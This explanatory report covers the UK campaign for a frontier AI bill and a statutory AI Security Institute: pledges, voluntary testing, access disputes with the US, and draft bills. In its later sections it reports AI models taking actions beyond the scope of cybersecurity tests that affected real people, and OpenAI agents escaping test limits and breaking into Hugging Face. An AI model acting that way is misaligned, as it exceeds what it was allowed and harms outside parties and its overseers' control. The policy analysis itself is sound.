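# The campaign for a UK frontier AI bill and a statutory AI Security Institute

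## Labour's 2024 pledge, the AI Security Institute and how a UK bill becomes law

The frontier AI bill, which the Labour Party promised in 2024, would put legal duties on the few companies that train the most powerful AI models. MPs, peers, campaign groups and think tanks have since pressed the Labour government to introduce it and to give a basis in law to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models. By early December 2026 the government had done neither. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs published in October, found that the government had relied on international summits and testing instead of introducing such legislation. On 30 November the government was still asking developers to be open about risks and offering them the Institute's help in evaluating their models (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

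"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier when Labour made its promise is well behind it now. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a letter, and its developer cannot foresee every use that customers will find for it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power, money and specialist staff that only a few companies attempt it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

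### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the general election that brought it to power. In the chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, the party promised to ensure that companies develop AI safely by introducing "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It did not say which companies it meant, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024).

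The manifesto doesn't explain why the regulation should cover only a handful of companies, but the paragraphs around the promise make the reasoning fairly plain. Labour wanted the AI industry to grow. In the same chapter, it promised to support the sector through its industrial strategy and to remove planning barriers to new data centres, and regulating every firm that builds or uses AI would have worked against both. Peter Kyle, Labour's science and technology spokesman before the election, had also linked the gravest dangers, such as AI helping terrorists build weapons, to the models of a small group of companies. A law aimed at that group would not apply to the far larger number of businesses that build products on somebody else's model. The European Union's AI Act is much broader. *King's Speech* (2024), from the technology news site UKTN, summarises the Act as sorting AI into four levels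 of risk and banning some uses outright.

Kyle had given slightly more detail than the manifesto. According to UKTN, he told the BBC that a Labour government would impose a "statutory code" requiring AI developers to share their safety test data with the government and the Institute. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, described the plan in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* as putting the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing. This means basing them in an Act of Parliament, which ministers alone cannot change. On this account, the original idea was fairly modest, as Labour meant only to make sure that companies did what they had already agreed to do.

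The new government set out its plans on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech, the list of intended laws that the monarch reads to Parliament. In the official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the UK government undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. In June, Labour had promised to introduce regulation for nearly the same developers, but the government now promised only to look for a suitable law.

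The layout of the published text supports the same reading. After most of the promises that needed a law, officials printed the name of the bill in square brackets. The sentence just before the one on AI, about workers' rights, ends with "Employment Rights Bill"; the sentence on AI has no bracket. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing notes for the speech, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), describe each planned bill and list none on AI. They do include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the King did not mention. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*, an explainer from a think tank, counted 40 bills in the speech and notes together. Four of those were to appear first in draft, a form that governments use when they want comments on a text before Parliament begins on it, but none of the four was an AI bill.

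Davies (2024) wrote for Euronews that many people had expected a bill that day, and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had stopped short of proposing any specific laws. UKTN was more hopeful and treated the sentence as a first concrete step, though not as an explicit commitment to a bill. Rough, looking back from 2026, calls the speech a "similar commitment" to the manifesto. This is fair about the aim but overstates the strength of the commitment. The July wording did not require ministers to name a bill, publish a draft or meet a date, so they could keep to it for years by consulting and thinking.

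The July 2024 King's Speech did not rule out a bill either. The Institute for Government points out that governments can introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech, so ministers could still have brought one forward during the session. No court can enforce a manifesto or a King's Speech. Ministers are held to them by political pressure, and the speech gave critics much less to hold them to.

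### The approach that Labour inherited

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had decided against a new AI law for the time being. Before the election, the law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) explained that existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, using their existing powers and a shared set of general principles. A medicines regulator would look at AI in a medical device, and a financial regulator at AI in a bank's lending decisions. The government described this as "cross-sectoral principles and a context-specific framework", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the UK's digital regulation landscape*, and added international work and voluntary measures for developers.

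There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on where people use it, and a financial regulator understands lending better than any new AI authority would. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the AI company Luminance, told UKTN in 2024 that a single set of rules for such a varied technology would be rigid and soon out of date.

Each of these regulators oversees the use of AI in its own sector, and none is responsible for the companies that train general-purpose models and release them to everybody at once. If a new model could give real help to someone designing a biological weapon, no sector regulator would have had the job of checking for that before release. Labour also doubted that the regulators could handle AI within their own sectors. In its manifesto, it called them "ill-equipped" for fast technological change, and Darren Jones, a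 senior Labour minister, had told UKTN that they lacked both the capacity to oversee AI and any formal way of coordinating. The party proposed a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and approve new products faster. The office was never meant to supervise model developers. Labour's promised binding regulation was supposed to cover them, as an extra layer above the sector regulators.

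The Conservatives relied on voluntary commitments from developers, which are promises to test their models and give governments access to them. No court can enforce these promises. As UKTN noted, companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft had no legal duty to give the government their safety information, though some developers had supplied it to the Institute.

### The AI Security Institute

Sunak launched the Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit, which his government hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of specialists that the government had spent four months assembling, and kept the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. Ministers tasked it with testing new frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister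 launches new AI Safety Institute*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies provided statements welcoming it.

The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the reasons for creating the body. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required sensitive information that governments hold and companies do not, such as the information needed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is any good. Ministers therefore gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The third was to work "on a voluntary basis".

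Its first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model could give to criminals, terrorists or hostile states, for instance with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, such as biased outputs, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people who try to break them
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it.

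In the same paper, the UK government said the Institute was "not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any AI system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. This was partly because evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do, so the tests could not have justified certifying a system as safe. Because the Institute is not a regulator, a company that agrees to testing can still release its model if the Institute finds problems.

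On 14 February 2025 Kyle, by then the cabinet minister for technology, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work would not change. According to the same document, the Institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs had been on the 2023 list, so its work did change. In Hogarth's view, the focus had been on security from the start.

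In law, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Its website describes it as a directorate (a division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The Institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* covers the move in one sentence, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to found the Institute, rename it, narrow its work or move it, and they would not need one to close it. When the Institute opened, the government spoke of putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", but did not give it a statutory one, which is much of what the campaign seeks.

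The Institute has support in both main parties. When MPs questioned Burnham, a Labour prime minister, on 30 November 2026, he credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### How a promise becomes an Act

Parliament works in sessions, each opened by a King's Speech that the government writes and the monarch reads. Sessions usually last about a year, according to the Institute for Government's *King's Speech*, but the one that began in July 2024 lasted 21 months. It ended on 29 April 2026 and the next opened on 13 May, according to *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Parliamentary time is short and departments compete for it. A bill that isn't finished in time lapses at the end of the session unless Parliament agrees to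 carry it over. The May 2026 speech came with a list of 37 bills, an unusually high number according to the Institute for Government (2026), and seven of them were unfinished bills from the previous session.

Most new Acts begin as government bills, which ministers introduce and civil servants draft. A bill goes through the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. In each House, members debate the general idea, examine the text clause by clause, then vote on the final version. Once both Houses agree on the same text, the monarch gives formal assent and the bill becomes an Act. A government with a majority in the Commons can normally get its bills through. The Lords can delay and revise bills, but by convention they do not vote down one that the governing party promised in its manifesto. This convention would very probably protect a frontier AI bill.

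Members who want something ministers have not proposed can table an amendment, which is a proposal to add, remove or rewrite part of a bill already before Parliament. An amendment must fall within the bill's subject, so campaigners for AI rules first need to find a bill close enough to AI. The government can usually defeat amendments it dislikes in the Commons, but it can lose votes in the Lords, where no party has a majority. If the Lords passes an amendment, the Commons decides whether to accept it, and the bill may pass between the Houses several times before one gives way. Ministers often avoid a defeat by offering a milder amendment of their own.

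An MP or peer who is not a minister can also introduce a whole bill, known as a private member's bill. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes these as a chance for backbenchers of all parties to pass their own laws, but elsewhere the Institute for Government calls the idea that they have a reasonable prospect of passing without government support "essentially a fiction". MPs get their slots largely by ballot, the debates fall on Fridays, when many members are in their constituencies, and opponents can talk until the time runs out. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, explains that a bill that starts in the Lords also needs an MP to adopt it in the Commons. Most sponsors know this, and use such bills to put a worked-out text in front of ministers and make them state a position.

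Select committees are small groups of MPs or peers from several parties who study a subject, question ministers and witnesses, and publish recommendations. The government is expected to reply but need not agree. A committee cannot change the law, but it can get answers on the record. Burnham made his remarks about the Institute at a session of the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees and questions the prime minister directly. Byrne asked him there whether the AI companies would follow the safety principles he had just announced.

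An Act rarely contains every detail, and often gives ministers the power to make more specific rules later, known as secondary legislation or regulations. Parliament can approve or reject these but can hardly ever amend them, and it spends far less time on them than on a bill. Regulations suit a technology that changes every few months because ministers can update a definition without a new Act. However, this power does not oblige ministers to make any rules. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 already allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to deal with illegal material that AI generates. They had not used this power when Rough wrote in October 2026.

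## What the Institute can test by agreement and what it cannot compel

Without a frontier AI Act or equivalent regulations, the AI Security Institute can test only the models that developers agree to show it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the Institute had worked on over 30 models since November 2023, both before and after release, and always in "voluntary collaboration" with the developers. The Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it that power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

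### What the developers promised

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That year, some developers promised UK officials early or priority access to their models for safety research.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies, including the three that had made the earlier promise, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for safety tests before release (Jackson, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, 2025). Labour's bill was supposed to make this agreement binding.

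In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused the Institute access to models before release and to report its reasons, according to Wired-Gov, a site that republishes official notices. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* explains that the committee feared the Institute was struggling to get unreleased models because it could not compel developers to share them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through on the agreed access by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand.

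The second set of promises dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, including before release, and to publish a policy on which risks they would treat as intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to explain publicly how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment. The words "if at all" mean that a company could give no government access to its model, say so publicly, and still claim to have met that commitment.

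Many companies have published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares a dozen of them and finds shared features, such as capability thresholds that would require new protections and conditions for halting a release. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its policy.

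Developers have made similar agreements with the United States. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, describes memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that provide for access to major new models before and after release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed by May 2026, which meant that every major US frontier developer was taking part. These agreements are also voluntary, but the companies are American, and later in 2026 the US government began to take a position on which other governments could see their models.

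### From access to findings

The company first decides whether to offer the Institute a particular model, and when. No British rule sets a minimum number of days for testing, so a developer could hand a model over shortly before launch and still say that the Institute had seen it before release. Even a test before release may come well after the company has started using the model internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report from November, lists weak controls on this internal use as a gap in the UK's framework.

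Outsiders often can't tell which companies have given access. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test. Yet in June a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good commercial reasons for confidentiality, but it makes broken promises hard to spot, and ministers seem to relax it when they have good news.

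The company then decides how much access to give. The public version of a model has safeguards, the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns little about what it could do for somebody who got past the refusal. To measure the underlying ability, the Institute needs a version with the safeguards switched off. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps it find weaknesses in them. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing this kind of access, including tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public. A less willing company could provide only the public version and still say its model had been tested.

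Once the Institute has a model, it chooses its own tests within the areas the government has set, and its staff tell the developer what they find. A written answer on AI safety, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describes the Institute's role as assessing safeguards and suggesting mitigations. The answer, given in April 2026, repeats the figure of over 30 models that Narayan had given the previous October, so the published total is little guide to the recent pace of testing.

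There is decent evidence that developers act on the advice. In another answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister credits the Institute with finding a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri speak of dozens. Neither source gives the number of reported problems that companies left unfixed, which is the figure that would matter most for the argument over legislation.

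The findings also go to ministers. On 30 November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Parliament and the public see less of the findings. In 2024, the Science Committee asked for a list of the models tested before release, a summary of the results and a note of any changes the Institute had requested.

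The Institute's dependence on companies' goodwill has not stopped it from publishing some uncomfortable results. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that models had taken actions outside the scope of its cybersecurity tests, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this behaviour in nine of 43 test runs of its own model, Mythos 5. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI models had also misbehaved and that the Institute changed its testing procedures. The disclosure reflected badly on both companies and on the Institute's own procedures.

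If the Institute finds a danger and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead. Officials can argue with the company, warn ministers or publish what they know, and a company that cares about its reputation would probably listen. But *Guardrails for growth* notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of Commons questions, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out to ministers that the Institute's work on models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. It isn't clear from her remark whether the Institute had tested that version of Grok, or for that risk.

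### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Campaigners used Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as their test case. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published a first, short account of its safety testing only in mid-April. In late August, PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI, released an open letter about this to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Over 60 British politicians from several parties had signed it.

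In one footnote of its later evidence to MPs, PauseAI UK (2026) dates the letter to December 2025, but in another it places the letter before an August 2025 report in TIME magazine. The letter must have first appeared in August.

The letter accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without publishing the safety testing details it had promised or making clear what part government testers had played. The signatories were worried about the precedent, and did not allege that the model had harmed anyone or that Google had skipped its own tests. According to PauseAI UK, TIME then confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given government testers access to the model before release.

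Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, including by the Institute and other outside testers. This is consistent with the complaint about timing, since the Institute could have tested the model after the public had started using it.

Whether Google kept its promises depends on the promise in question. The Seoul commitments ask companies to assess risks before deployment but do not say that the UK's Institute must take part, so Google has a defence on that point. Its defence on transparency is weaker, because for weeks people could use the model but could not read about its safety tests. If the Bletchley agreement meant what Jackson's account suggests, government testing after release came too late to honour it.

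Calling models "experimental" caused a further problem. Hersey reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025) that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. If a developer can give a model to the public and call it an experiment, it can choose when its promises about release begin to apply. A statute could define release, which the voluntary commitments left to the companies.

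Google later gave the Institute access to Gemini 3 before deployment. The letter may have helped, though nobody has shown that it did. Supporters of the voluntary approach could fairly say that Google corrected its practice without a law. PauseAI UK drew the opposite conclusion, telling MPs that voluntary sharing had not been enough to get the Institute the information it needed. The Gemini case supports that claim for one model, but it does not show how often the same thing has happened without a campaign group noticing.

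### Whether the UK retained access or had to renegotiate it

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving the Institute access. Jones reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the Institute before a release. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

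Signs of this had appeared over the summer. In June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Kelly recalled in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

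On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior US official also gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said that the policy applied to every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

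On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised the report as saying that American developers could again share models with the Institute before release without coming into conflict with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before the request became public.

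Narayan made a statement to Parliament the following day. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that the Institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

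One can read this as evidence that the voluntary system works. The United Kingdom settled a dispute with its closest ally over some of the world's most sensitive technology in a few weeks, without a law or a public row. Some testing continued in the meantime. The Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, according to a Cabinet Office statement reproduced in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The companies also have a reason to cooperate, because the Institute finds faults in their products that they can fix before customers or criminals find them.

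The other reading is that the UK had to negotiate again for access it thought it already had. It succeeded this time, but Narayan announced no lasting agreement and gave no terms. "Retain" is not quite accurate, because access had lapsed for at least some models. By the time the White House changed its mind, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for nearly three weeks, too late for a test before release. The one model Narayan named came from Google, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

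The second reading fits the events better. A voluntary system can survive one reluctant company if the others keep cooperating, and public criticism may persuade that company to cooperate too. In September the pressure on the companies came from their own government, which has far more influence over them than British ministers do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the Institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggest that it develop work that depends less on that access.

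A British statute might not have solved the problem. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A developer facing both a British duty and an American ban might keep its model out of the UK. Still, the White House had only made a request, and a company with a legal duty to the Institute would have had a stronger reason to refuse it, at least for models it wanted to sell in Britain.

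### The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report

Testing before release also does little about incidents inside a developer's own operations. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Science Committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

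UK law appears to have placed no such requirement on OpenAI, as the developer. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the UK's framework and says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems.

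UK cybersecurity regulations require certain providers of essential and digital services to report significant incidents, and data protection law can require an organisation to report a breach of personal data. Whether either applied to Hugging Face would depend on its services in the UK, what the agents accessed and whom that affected. Both duties fall on the organisation that was broken into, which may not know that an AI system was responsible.

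PauseAI UK had described this weakness to MPs six months before the break-in. The cybersecurity rules measure an incident by its effects, such as how long the disruption lasts and how many users it affects. If an AI system failed in an unfamiliar way but caused little disruption, the operator might not have to report it. If the operator did report it, nothing in the rules would require the incident to be recorded as an AI failure or the details to be sent to the Institute. The same fault could then appear at another organisation that used the same model.

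If the agents had broken into a British water company and staff had stopped them before the supply failed, the company might not have had to report the break-in, because the rules are based on disruption. OpenAI would have had no duty to tell the Institute that its agents had escaped. In his October statement, Narayan recognised part of this problem, saying that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses and was planning its own response to serious harm caused by AI agents. Three days before that statement, according to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

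## What a frontier AI bill would require of developers

The government has never published a frontier AI bill, so the only evidence of what one would contain comes from press reports and ministers' remarks, which point to three versions between 2024 and 2026. Campaigners and think tanks have been far more specific. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, and ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, have each produced a complete bill, and others have published outlines.

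### What ministers had in mind

The short bill of 2024 is the best sourced of the three. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics, summarised media reports that DSIT wanted the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, into an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. Companies would also have had to provide their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, a trade press report from early 2025.

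The two accounts are consistent, because the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to tests before release, but both are second-hand. Computing repeats a Guardian story in which a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals", while another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas. Both sources could be right if officials had written a draft that ministers had not agreed to. The bill's main aim is fairly well established, but nobody has reported how it would have defined the companies, how long the testers would have had, or what would have happened after a bad result.

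The phrase "making the commitments binding" might have covered the promises made at Seoul as well as those made at Bletchley. If Parliament had put the Seoul promises into law as they stood, a company that had set itself a lax risk threshold could have complied without changing anything. The Tony Blair Institute warned that not all of the promises would translate easily into legal duties, and advised ministers against copying them into an Act.

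By mid-2025 ministers had a broader bill in mind. Tech Monitor, citing the Guardian, reported that the minister Peter Kyle wanted to introduce it in the next parliamentary session and that it would cover both safety and copyright. Kyle gave little detail. That summer a peer asked when the government would publish its consultation paper on the bill. Lord Vallance, the science minister, ruled out September and would not give another date, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*.

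A bill that also covered copyright might have tightened the rules on safety while loosening those on training data. The lawyer John Buyers explains in an article by Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that under existing law a company may train a model in the UK only on material that it owns or has a licence to use. A company that breaks this rule risks a civil claim from the rights holders, but probably not prosecution. In early 2025 the government was planning to let AI companies train on copyrighted works, which publishers and artists loudly opposed.

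The least is known about the third version. In September 2026 press reports suggested that ministers under Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, had explored a law on testing before release. This sounds close to the 2024 plan, but the two can't be compared without a text. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, Burnham's business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

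### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes introduced his bill in November 2023, seven months before Labour's manifesto, and it isn't really a frontier AI bill. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* would oblige the government to create an AI Authority to check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities, review older laws and accredit independent auditors. Holmes told peers that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

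The duties on companies would come through regulations, which ministers would have to make:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would appoint an AI officer to ensure that it does so safely, ethically and without bias.
- Anyone involved in training AI would give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had informed consent.
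- Suppliers of AI products would give customers clear warnings and labels, and a chance to refuse consent.
- Businesses would let accredited outsiders audit their systems.

The bill has no size or capability threshold. Read literally, it would require both OpenAI and a hairdresser with a booking chatbot to have an AI officer, although the Authority would have to bear in mind that burdens should be proportionate. The bill does much less about the dangers behind Labour's pledge. The statement that businesses "should" test their AI thoroughly is only a principle for the Authority to consider. The bill does not require companies to show models to the government, report incidents or delay releases.

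The first version of Holmes's bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024 but never went to the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*. Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) notes that the general election then forced it to start again. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, still centred on an AI Authority. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) records only a first reading, which is a formality without a debate, and the bill would have lapsed when the session ended in April 2026.

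### ControlAI's licensing plan and its superintelligence bill

ControlAI has published two designs. The shorter one, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would make the AI Security Institute the regulator and require developers to get a licence before training any model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. To get a licence, a developer would submit plans for reducing risk that match its Seoul commitments, including a way to shut the system down.

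Cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a separate licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A data centre at that limit would have to run non-stop for over three years to reach the training threshold, so the rule would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model on their own. This is presumably meant to stop developers from avoiding a licence by splitting training across sites. Businesses that build applications on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, which they would get automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

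Some bans would apply to models of any size. No system would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its assigned environment, or improve other AI systems. Taken literally, the ban on improving other AI systems would stop an AI company from using AI coding tools on its own models.

The longer design is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a full draft law that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill of that name in the Commons in September 2026. Sobel's bill has very little chance of becoming law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower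 measures on national security risks. ControlAI also says in its *Campaign Statement* that it has presented a full draft of a "surgical" AI bill to Number 10, but it isn't clear how closely that draft resembles Sobel's bill.

ControlAI's published draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Much of the draft concerns what ControlAI calls precursors, because waiting for such a system to appear would defeat the purpose. The precursors are computing power, automated AI research, and four skills that a model can exercise without real human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology.

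The draft would make it a crime to work towards superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, to help develop it, or to do anything designed to materially improve one of the four skills. This scope is much broader than the draft's title suggests. A company that trained a model to break into computer networks on its own, so that banks could test their defences, could be committing an offence, and good intentions would be no defence. The draft is more careful than the licensing plan about automated research, which it would prohibit only where the AI works with "material autonomy", choosing goals or methods that no person has approved in advance.

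The home secretary would also have to set precautions for companies developing AI, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Before making these rules, the home secretary would have to show Parliament which threats the rules address and why they go no further than necessary, and would have to review that reasoning at least every six months afterwards.

### Rules for models as well as uses

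Most campaigners want something between Holmes's general rules and ControlAI's ban. Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on UK AI regulation, argues for one such approach in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026). Ritchie wants the Seoul commitments enforced and tests required before release, while sector regulators continue to oversee how people use AI. Ritchie compares this with the law on cars, which covers both driving and seatbelts.

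Part of the argument is about efficiency. If the government wants chatbots to resist users who try to talk them out of their safeguards, it can ask the few developers to fix this once, or ask thousands of businesses that use their models, most of which have neither the expertise nor the access to do it. Ritchie also argues that some dangers come from the model itself, such as real help with a biological weapon or behaviour that escapes human control. A hospital or bank that buys the model can't remove them.

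This argument is persuasive, but sector regulators would still be needed, and Ritchie does not suggest otherwise. The Tony Blair Institute stressed that safety also depends on how businesses build a model into their products and who uses it.

The Tony Blair Institute's paper proposed more cautious requirements. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily agree with all of it. It supported binding duties on risk management and reporting, but argued that a restrictive regime was not justified in September 2024 because the models of the day posed limited security risks. That premise is now much harder to defend. Ritchie points out that Anthropic's Mythos has since uncovered thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. The paper's doubts about whether Britain could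 enforce such rules alone remain much more convincing.

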